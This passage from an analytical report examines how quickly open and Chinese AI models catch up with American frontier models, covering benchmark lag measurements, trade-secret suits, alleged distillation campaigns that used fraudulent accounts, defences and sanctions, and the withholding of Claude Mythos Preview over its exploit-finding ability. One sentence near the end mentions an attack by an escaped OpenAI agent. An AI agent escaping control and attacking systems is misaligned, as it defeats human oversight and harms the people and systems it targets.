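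Aschenbrenner was right about where the next advance would come from, since o1 appeared three months later. R1's score suggests that his estimate of its value was also reasonable. In the earlier example on chip controls, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute falls 2.1 years behind if costs drop threefold a year. A secret that multiplied the leader's effective compute by ten would create the same lag, as long as the rival neither learned it nor found a substitute in that time.

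Rivals needed about four months to catch up with o1. It isn't obvious that tighter security at OpenAI would have slowed them, because there is no public evidence that DeepSeek or Moonshot stole anything, and OpenAI itself announced the main idea. DeepSeek then published its method, and once one follower has done that, the remaining rivals don't need to rediscover it.

Keeping a method secret makes more sense when outsiders can't detect it in the product, as with a better way to clean data. Several such techniques together could give a company a lasting advantage even if each is modest, and this may partly explain the large developer effects among small models. The techniques can still spread if employees who use them every day take jobs elsewhere.

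### Staff who leave

California law voids nearly every contract clause that would stop an employee from joining a competitor, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there. A researcher who knows how one company trains its models can therefore resign and start work at another the following week. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and other laboratories for a new AI division. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

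California does protect trade secrets, so a company can sue if a former employee takes confidential files or a competitor uses them. Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former employee in August 2025 and OpenAI a month later. According to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*, xAI claimed that eight people had taken source code for its chatbot Grok and other confidential information when they left to join OpenAI.

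Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026, finding allegations about OpenAI's own conduct "notably absent". xAI had offered no facts to show that OpenAI had encouraged the employees to take secrets, or that they had used any after joining the company. She allowed xAI to revise its complaint, and the new version focused on one engineer, Xuechen Li. She dismissed that version on 15 June, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* adds that this dismissal was final, so xAI cannot file the suit again.

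The judge ruled only on whether xAI's complaint described a wrong by OpenAI, so the case never established whether the employees had taken anything. But it shows how hard it is to hold the new employer responsible, because the former employer has to connect the hiring company to the theft, and most of the evidence for that lies inside the hiring company. This suit was also about copied files, which leave traces on a computer, while a researcher who remembers that rewarding the final answer works better than building a tree search leaves none. Using that knowledge at a new job might still break the law if the method was a trade secret, but the former employer would struggle to prove it.

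## How long a lead lasts: measurements from 2024 to 2026

DeepSeek and Moonshot took about four months to match o1, but one case cannot show how long a lead usually lasts. Several organisations have tried to measure this since 2024. Most compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers do not release the weights, because the comparison shows how soon a capability leaves its first developer's control.

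### Counting back from a score

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking the later model's score on a test and finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. The lag is the time between that day and the later model's release.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) applied this method to the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, and the first closed model to reach that level, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had come out 64 days earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on 3 December, so the lag had grown by 29 days, to 93.

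Open models' lag grows by a day every day, then drops when a stronger open model appears. Suppose open developers release a better model every 100 days, and each one is 64 days behind on release. The lag then swings between 64 and 164 days and averages 114. Measuring only on release days would give a lag of about two months, compared with almost four when averaging over all days.

Raschka found that Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on its release day, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December 2026. These figures show no steady trend.

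The gap found by counting back can also differ from the length of a particular lead. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook it on Raschka's index in November, so Fable 5 stayed ahead of open models for up to 148 days. By counting back, Kimi was only 64 days behind when it overtook Fable 5, because it had also reached the level of a newer model.

The length of a lead that has not ended is a forecast. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (July 2026), the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 counted back to estimate that Kimi K3 was four to five months behind the American frontier. The analyst also forecast that Chinese developers would take nearly nine months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched for selected users in April.

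### Epoch AI's three estimates

In 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI reported a lag of about one year, according to TIME. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that the lag ranged from 5 to 22 months depending on the task. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average since January 2023 at 3.5 months, and in May 2026 it put the average for the year so far at four months.

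It would be easy to conclude that open developers had nearly caught up by 2025 and then slipped back. But Epoch also changed its method. The later estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A statistical model gives each AI model a capability, c, and each benchmark a difficulty, d, and a slope, s. It chooses these numbers so that the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s·(c − d)))

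fits all the known results as closely as possible. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope sets how sharply scores rise with capability. This lets Epoch compare models that took different tests.

Epoch also counts an open model as having caught up when the two scores are too close to separate statistically. By this rule, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, scoring 125 to GPT-4's 126. If the open model had to score higher, the lag for 2026 would be six months instead of four.

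Epoch AI also changed how it averaged the gap. In October 2025 it averaged over score levels, which gave more weight to periods of rapid progress, and in May 2026 it averaged over days. The 90 per cent interval around the October figure ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months, so the later figure of four months is not evidence that the gap has widened.

Open models may lag closed ones by more than the estimated four months. Epoch AI found that the best open model was on average 8 points behind the best closed one, and compared this gap with the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

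Estimates of how far Llama 3.1 405B trailed closed models vary widely. It took 16 months to match GPT-4, but Raschka found it 71 days behind the frontier, and Epoch AI later rated it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time. All three results can be right, because an open model that matched GPT-4 was already close to the frontier. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's GPT-4o of November 2024 scored little more than three points above the original GPT-4.

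Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete to estimate that open models lagged closed ones by 4.4 months. In Mozilla's fit, task length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

Such extrapolations are unreliable. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) drew a line through the shrinking gap on one index and found that it reached zero on that date. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on the same day. Doubleword, an AI company, did not take its own prediction seriously. It pointed out that a single benchmark gives an incomplete picture and repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks.

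### How the test changes the answer

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis gave it a higher combined score than Claude Fable 5 on benchmarks they had selected. By other measures, Kimi K3 was months behind.

| Measure | Kimi K3's position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis's combined score | ahead of Claude Fable 5 | Cloutier and colleagues |
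| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months behind | scaling01 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 95 days behind when the weights came out | Raschka |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind | scaling01 |
| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | below GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old | scaling01 |

Short coding problems and agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over several steps, make up 58 per cent of the weight in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Kimi K3 is strong at both. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it and partly because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work.

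Developers can also train towards a test if they know what is in it. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which are private, so developers should not have seen their questions. For each 5 per cent step in score, it measures how long after the first closed model an open model reached it. The lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 on private ones. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, presumes that leading Chinese developers concentrate slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, because they want to appear close behind, but he thinks it would be naive to explain their scores by this alone.

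The private figure may be too high. Some testers protect their questions by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can lower the scores. OpenAI also had some access to FrontierMath, which could have raised its models' results. The measured gap also depends on how answers are scored, even when the questions stay the same. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) rescored a test of how well models turn reports of cyber threats into detection rules. On one part, the typical open model scored 0.63 under both methods, but the typical closed model went from 0.43 to 0.70, which turned the open model's lead into a deficit.

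Cloutier and colleagues object to tracking models over several years with any fixed set of benchmarks, because a benchmark designed to separate the models of its day stops doing so once most models score near its ceiling. SemiAnalysis therefore divides the record into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and uses different tests for each. In its account, one laboratory jumps ahead at the start of an era, and others then work out what it did and catch up. Open models took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. In the latest era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

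The objection is fair, but the halving rests on only three eras, and Cloutier and colleagues chose the eras, models and tests with hindsight. They also count the lag as over once an open model matches the era's first closed model. In the latest era, OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average, so they had newer models by then. *How far behind are open models* finds the opposite trend, with the gap smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and growing since.

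Open models seem to be weak at long tasks. Mozilla reports a test in which models had to find several facts scattered through a million tokens of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41. On professional knowledge work, Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, so graders would prefer its work about 63 per cent of the time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models about seven months behind in reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, and six to seven months behind in cyber capability. The lag is shorter in some practical work. *Archi* (2026), a trial of AI assistants for operating the CMS particle detector, found that the best open model matched a closed one released about four months earlier.

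All these counts start when the leader's model becomes public. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, possibly in an earlier version, from 24 February 2026. Mythos Preview scored about the same as Fable 5 on Epoch's index. Counting from that February date instead of Fable 5's release in June would put Amazon Ergo 280 days behind instead of 175. Followers have unreleased models too, so the true correction is the difference between the leader's delay and the follower's, which outsiders seldom know.

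### The lag between closed developers

The leading closed developers catch up with one another faster than open developers catch up with them. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 when it came out on 18 November 2025. OpenAI passed that score 23 days later with GPT-5.2, and Anthropic passed it after 79 days with Claude Opus 4.6. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 was still two points short when it came out 153 days after Gemini 3 Pro. Meta's closed model Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored about the same as Opus 4.6 had 62 days earlier.

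These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by only 0.3 points, so the two were effectively level. The comparison covers only one period, but it suggests that a closed developer's lead over its best-funded rivals lasts weeks to a few months.

Some of these rivals could not have been copying. Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that a follower that understood a new model's methods on release day would still have to train its own model, which might take three months. OpenAI can hardly have built GPT-5.2 in response to a Google model released 23 days earlier. OpenAI was working towards the same level at the same time, and would probably have reached it even if Google had released nothing.

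Developers with less compute are usually further behind. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. A company can keep its weights private and still fall behind. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, scaling01 found that Google's trend had fallen behind that of the Chinese developers.

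### The cost of running the weights

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up about 1.56 terabytes. For the model to run at a useful speed, the weights have to fit in the processors' memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes, so holding the weights alone takes 12 of these chips, more than the eight in a standard server.

At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, two such servers would cost about $420,000 a year. Most individuals could not afford to run them permanently, but a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could. Renting them for a day would cost about $1,150, compared with the $240 that Cottier estimated for BLOOM in 2022.

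People with less hardware have to use smaller models. Mozilla reports that on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the best model that runs on a single server is 10 points below the top, and the best that runs on a single graphics processor is 23 points below. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier's earlier performance within a year. Someone with one good card therefore gets a given capability several months after the first large open model has it.

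In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27 per cent named the cost of infrastructure or compute as a difficulty with open models, while only 17 per cent said the models were not good enough. Many users pay a hosting company to run the models, so they don't need their own hardware. One such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day.

A hosting company can refuse customers, much as OpenAI can, but a customer it turns away can try another host. Some developers also try to control hosts through licence terms. Lambert (2026) notes in *Open Language Models* that Kimi K3's licence requires hosting services above a $20 million threshold to make a separate agreement. Courts have not tested many of these terms, and a licence is unlikely to deter someone who already intends to break the law.

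### When AI does the research

Developers increasingly use AI in their own research. Whether this lengthens or shortens the lag depends on who has the tools. Suppose a follower is four months behind, and a new tool doubles the leader's pace from today.

- If the follower gets the tool today as well, it needs only two months to reach the leader's present level, so the lag halves.
- If the follower must first reach the leader's present level to build such a tool, that takes four months, and then its pace doubles too. It remains four months behind, but the leader now makes twice as much progress in four months as it used to.
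- If the follower's pace never increases, the lag keeps growing. The follower will take 16 months longer than the leader to reach the level that the leader reaches a year from now.

Epoch AI's Anson Ho gives a reason to expect something like the third case. Frontier companies have the best models and enough chips to run many copies of them, so they could speed up their research more than their rivals can. The capability gap might then widen even if the compute gap stayed the same. In April 2026 he thought the speedup so far was perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and he expected it to become so within a few years.

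Followers have such tools too. Anyone with the hardware can run Kimi K3, which scaling01 reports matched Fable 5 at writing GPU kernels, the low-level code that makes a chip run a model efficiently. Researchers need such code to test new designs cheaply. Followers can also pay to use the leaders' models, as Eric Jang did when he used Claude to rebuild AlphaGo Zero. To keep its advantage, a leader has to withhold its best research tools and give up the income from selling them.

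The measured lags show no self-sustaining speed-up among the leaders. If the leaders had begun one that followers didn't share, open models should be falling steadily further behind. Epoch's average lag hardly changed between its last two estimates, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days was the shortest of the five release-day lags that Raschka gives. In about five years of data, scaling01 sees only one or two breaks in the trend, the first with reasoning models in 2024 and possibly another with agents in November 2025.

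Anthropic may be an exception. In scaling01's fitted trends, its models gained 25 points a year on Epoch's index, while OpenAI's and Moonshot's gained about 14 each. But Anthropic's figure drops to 18 without Mythos Preview, whose score scaling01 had to estimate. A larger training run could explain Mythos Preview's jump just as well as automated research could. If a company kept its fastest progress internal, the lag between public models would not reflect it until the company released a model.

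## Copying a model from its outputs, 2023 to 2026

American officials and developers have another explanation for how closely Chinese open models follow the leaders. They accuse Chinese companies of training on the answers of Claude, GPT and other American models. A company that sells access to a model can't entirely prevent this, because a rival can train on any answer the company sells.

### From probabilities to written answers

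Distillation began as a way for developers to shrink their own models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network to match the probabilities that a large one gave to every possible answer. Suppose that a teacher model continues "The sky was" with "blue" at a probability of 0.6, "grey" at 0.3 and "clear" at 0.1. Training adjusts the student to minimise

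loss = −Σ p · log q

where p is the teacher's probability for a word and q is the student's. If the student gives the three words 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the loss is 0.97 (using natural logarithms). It falls to its minimum of 0.90 when the two sets of probabilities match. If the student had seen only the word "blue", it would have learned nothing about how likely the other two were.

A confident teacher model gives almost all its probability to one answer, so the other answers hardly affect the loss. Hinton and his colleagues therefore raised every probability to the power 1/T and rescaled the results to add up to one. When T is 3, probabilities of 0.99, 0.009 and 0.001 become about 0.76, 0.16 and 0.08.

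They tested this on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. A small network made 146 mistakes when it trained alone, but only 74 when it learned from a large network that made 67. They then removed every 3 from the images used to train the small network. After they corrected its tendency to predict too few 3s, it recognised 98.6 per cent of them, because the large network's probabilities for images of other digits had indicated which ones looked a little like a 3.

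Customers of a commercial model usually see few or none of these probabilities, but they do get the text. A student model can learn to predict the teacher's answer word by word, as it would learn from any other document. If the answer includes the teacher's reasoning, the student also learns the steps.

A developer can also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, or have the teacher write new problems for the student to practise on. The student then isn't imitating the teacher's answers, so in principle it could become better than the teacher at some tasks.

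### What students learn

In March 2023 Taori, Gulrajani, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University showed in *Alpaca* how cheap distillation could be. They started with 175 tasks written by people and had one of OpenAI's models produce 52,000 more, with answers. They used these to train LLaMA, Meta's seven-billion-parameter language model. The answers cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. Five of the researchers then compared answers from the resulting model, Alpaca, and from the OpenAI model without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and OpenAI's 89 times. However, Alpaca also wrongly named Dar es Salaam, rather than Dodoma, as the capital of Tanzania.

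Two months later, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) explained in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* why such comparisons can mislead. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, most of it from ChatGPT. Paid reviewers rated about 70 per cent of the imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the models improved little or not at all on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving. They had learned to write fluent, confident and well-organised answers, and reviewers often missed the errors.

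Imitation models improved a lot with a stronger base model but barely with more imitation data. Imitation also worked much better for a narrow task. Training on ChatGPT's answers to a broad mixture of questions did not improve accuracy on a standard set of factual questions, but training on its answers to questions like those in the set improved it greatly.

DeepSeek's R1 paper of January 2025 gave a more encouraging result for imitators. DeepSeek trained six small open models on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 9.3 per cent for GPT-4o. DeepSeek also trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter base model, one on R1's answers and the other by reinforcement learning on its own attempts.

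| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, own attempts | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| 32 billion parameters, R1's answers | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

Imitation was cheaper and more effective here, though the student scored below its teacher on every test. The tests were objective, so style can't explain the gain. The result is still compatible with the 2023 paper, because competition mathematics is a narrow target and the base models were much stronger by 2025.

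Even a small number of examples can help. For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues selected 1,000 difficult problems with reasoning written by one of Google's models. Training an open model on these for 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips raised its AIME score from 26.7 to 50 per cent. Training on all 59,000 examples they had collected gave a score of 53.3 per cent, one more correct answer out of 30. The open model probably had most of the necessary ability already, and the examples taught it to use that ability.

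These results may overstate what a rival can gain from a closed model. DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning, but OpenAI shows its customers only summaries of its models' reasoning. The gains are also largest in mathematics, so a rival may gain less in other areas.

### The accusations

According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service as early as 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI complained about DeepSeek in a memo to the House of Representatives' China committee. The memo suggested that OpenAI's efforts to block distillation had not ended the practice, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*.

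In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, uncontroversial answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | coding, tool use, data analysis, computer vision |
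| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, tool use |

Anthropic says it traced some of the accounts to particular researchers and has high confidence in all three attributions. Outsiders can't check this, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The DeepSeek figure is also small compared with the roughly 800,000 examples DeepSeek prepared for R1, although *s1* shows that a few well-chosen examples can matter.

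Anthropic also warned that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. Gudibande and colleagues had found that their students picked up some of ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text than the base models. But a developer can leave refusals out of the training examples, and a student does not get the separate filters that companies run alongside their models.

The accusations grew during the year. In a letter to two senators on 10 June, Anthropic linked 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba's AI laboratory, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. WDEZ reported that by September Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and put the total for all suspected campaigns at nearly 200 million. Some of this increase may reflect better detection.

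### Where Kimi K3 came from

The dispute became diplomatic after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and claimed the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop K3. According to TechCentral's *Beijing warns of retaliation over US threats to Chinese AI firms*, he also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, probably for training.

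Moonshot told China's National Business Daily that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. On 27 July the Chinese commerce ministry said the American threats had no factual or legal basis, accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures.

Critics of the charge point to the dates. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, but it was on sale for only three days before its suspension, and it returned 15 days before Moonshot announced K3. Moonshot therefore had about 18 days to collect its answers, which is too short for Fable 5 to have shaped the first stage of training. That stage takes weeks or months for a model of K3's size.

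It could be long enough for the last stage. In February Anthropic had reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, and training on a modest number of examples can be quick. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also mentions one case of distillation involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model. Moonshot could therefore have made some use of Fable 5, but the dates make it unlikely that most of K3's ability came from that model. Moonshot could also have used older American models, which had been on sale for much longer.

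On 8 September the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader charge in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, and repeats the claim that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. China rejected the claims and again promised countermeasures if the United States used them to hold back Chinese companies.

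In the advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Three of them, Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1's release in January 2025. The agencies may have meant DeepSeek's later updates to R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025 too. The list for Moonshot oddly includes an open-weight model, GPT-oss-20b. These problems make the advisory a less reliable record of which models were used, but they don't disprove the charge.

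DeepSeek has said that it did not deliberately include OpenAI's outputs in V3's first stage of training, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A student model can therefore pick up a teacher model's phrases even if its developer never queries the teacher. Bessent's "watermarks", if he meant telltale wording, could also have come from such web pages.

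### How much distillation explains

The agencies infer from the size and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central. But those show only how much the companies wanted the data. Measuring its value would require training the same model with and without it, which nobody outside Moonshot can do for K3.

The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's models. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. The review shows that distillation is common in China, but much of this work concerns smaller, specialised models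 and offers little evidence of how companies catch up with the frontier.

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) supports sanctions for fraud but attributes R1's advance mainly to reinforcement learning. He expects that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress without ending it.

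The sceptics have the stronger case on the first stage of training, because DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and even 10 billion tokens of answers from American models would be less than a thousandth of that. Distilled text matters mainly in the later stages, when developers teach a model to reason, write code and use tools. Anthropic says the campaigns targeted those skills, which have a large effect on current benchmark scores.

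This division also bears on American chip controls. Anthropic argued in February that people wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed, because much of that progress depends on American models. It added that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. Reuters put more weight on how distillation could weaken the controls by letting developers build on American capabilities. Both can be true, since a developer needs chips to build a strong base model and can then use distillation to save some of the cost of refining it.

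More direct evidence came in late November, after American companies had tightened their defences. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cited a source saying better safeguards had helped delay Z.AI's next large model, GLM-5.5, which the company had planned to release that month. Another source said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. If these accounts are right, distillation was valuable enough that losing access to two suppliers caused delays.

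These accounts come from unnamed people, and the two companies did not respond to Reuters. The accounts are also hard to reconcile with Moonshot's release on 4 November of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was only 64 days behind the best closed models on Raschka's measure. Moonshot may have collected the data for that model before the safeguards improved, or it may have needed less data than its accusers think.

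A lack of computing power could be the larger obstacle. The Business Times also reported that Moonshot expected the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expected defences against distillation to affect intermediate releases sooner, and limits on remote computing to have more effect on the large training runs behind flagship models.

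### Making the outputs harder to use

Anthropic's models now show a summary of their reasoning before they answer, instead of the full text, as OpenAI's have done since o1. This withholds the training material that worked best in the experiments with R1 and *s1*. But a student model can still learn from the teacher's final answers or use the teacher as a grader, and developers can train on the full reasoning of open models such as R1. R1-Zero learned to reason without anyone else's examples. Summaries also make it harder for honest customers to see how the model reached its answer.

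Developers can defend their models more selectively by monitoring accounts for suspicious patterns. A single request for help with data analysis is ordinary, but tens of thousands of similar requests from coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. At the peak of the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly three million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each. Anthropic has built software to look for such patterns and tightened its checks on educational, research and start-up accounts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about suspected distillation in 2026.

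Smaller collections are much harder to detect. If 1,000 good examples can bring out an ability, a developer may be able to collect them without standing out from normal traffic. Fedasiuk argues that nobody can enforce a complete ban on distillation, because even a legitimate customer can use the answers it buys as training data.

The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive, to make them less useful for training. If this works, the distiller unknowingly pays for poor data. But a company that a provider wrongly suspects, such as a bank or hospital, would also get worse answers and might act on them without realizing it. Anthropic says it is developing similar measures that would not affect legitimate customers. Whether it can do so depends on how accurately it identifies distillers.

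On 22 October, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would have the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology work with companies to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* notes that the bill sets no deadline for the standards.

### Sanctions and open weights

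Distillation is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models. In April Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The draft, as described in The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, would require the government to identify companies in China and Russia that improperly copied American models and consider sanctions against them, including placement on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist that restricts access to American technology.

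Placement on that list could cut Moonshot off from chips, software and cloud services, so it would hurt the company even if it no longer needed Claude. Listing the company could not recall models it had already released. It might also provoke retaliation, and analysts warned in July that sanctions could endanger planned American–Chinese talks on AI safety. At meetings in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill and the government to put the accused laboratories on the list, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

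American companies also have reasons to resist broad restrictions. On 24 July, Nvidia, Meta, Palantir and dozens of others signed the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). They defend distillation as a widely used way to improve and test models, and ask governments to deal with unlawful extraction through targeted laws and contracts. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, but Anthropic had not. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

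OpenAI could sign this letter and still accuse DeepSeek of theft, because the letter defends the technique but not the use of fraudulent accounts. Many other signatories had a commercial interest in the outcome, since they host open models, build products on them or sell the chips that run them. American developers also learn from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its own model. The article also raises the objection that OpenAI and Anthropic trained on pirated books and other people's web pages.

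The US government was also reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. These models accounted for about 60 per cent of the tokens American companies used on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Restrictions would therefore heavily affect American users. Hugging Face had used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 that month to contain an attack by an escaped OpenAI agent, because the safeguards on American closed models hindered its defensive work.

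David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused the leading American laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. A ban on Chinese models could reduce their developers' income and keep the models out of American companies that obey it. It would do little against criminals, who could still download the files. An editor at the news site Semafor argued that nobody can stop software at the border and that strengthening one's own defences is better protection.

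Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, proposed that developers test each model and release its weights only if the risk falls below an agreed threshold. The rule would apply regardless of where a model comes from or how its developer trained it. China already requires safety and content reviews before a model's release, but its rules do not cover changes that users make later.

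## Holding back the strongest models, 2026

Bengio's rule concerns the release of weights. In 2026 developers and the American government also began to restrict models whose weights were already private, because they feared what customers might do with them through an online service.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not put the model on general sale. Mythos Preview could find flaws in software and write code to exploit them without human help. According to Quartz (2026), the company claimed that only the most skilled human researchers were better at this. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected such abilities to spread before long, possibly to people who would not use them safely.

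A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so has had no days to fix. The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Mythos* that selling Anthropic's model openly would have given attackers zero-days for essentially all the world's software. He contrasted this with GPT-2, which OpenAI had held back as a general precaution without knowing what people would do with it, whereas Anthropic already had a list of real flaws.

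Anthropic may have given up less by holding back Mythos than it seems. Logan Graham, who runs the company's tests for dangerous capabilities, told Axios that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). Graham said feedback from a small group that had tried the model first clearly favoured a limited launch.

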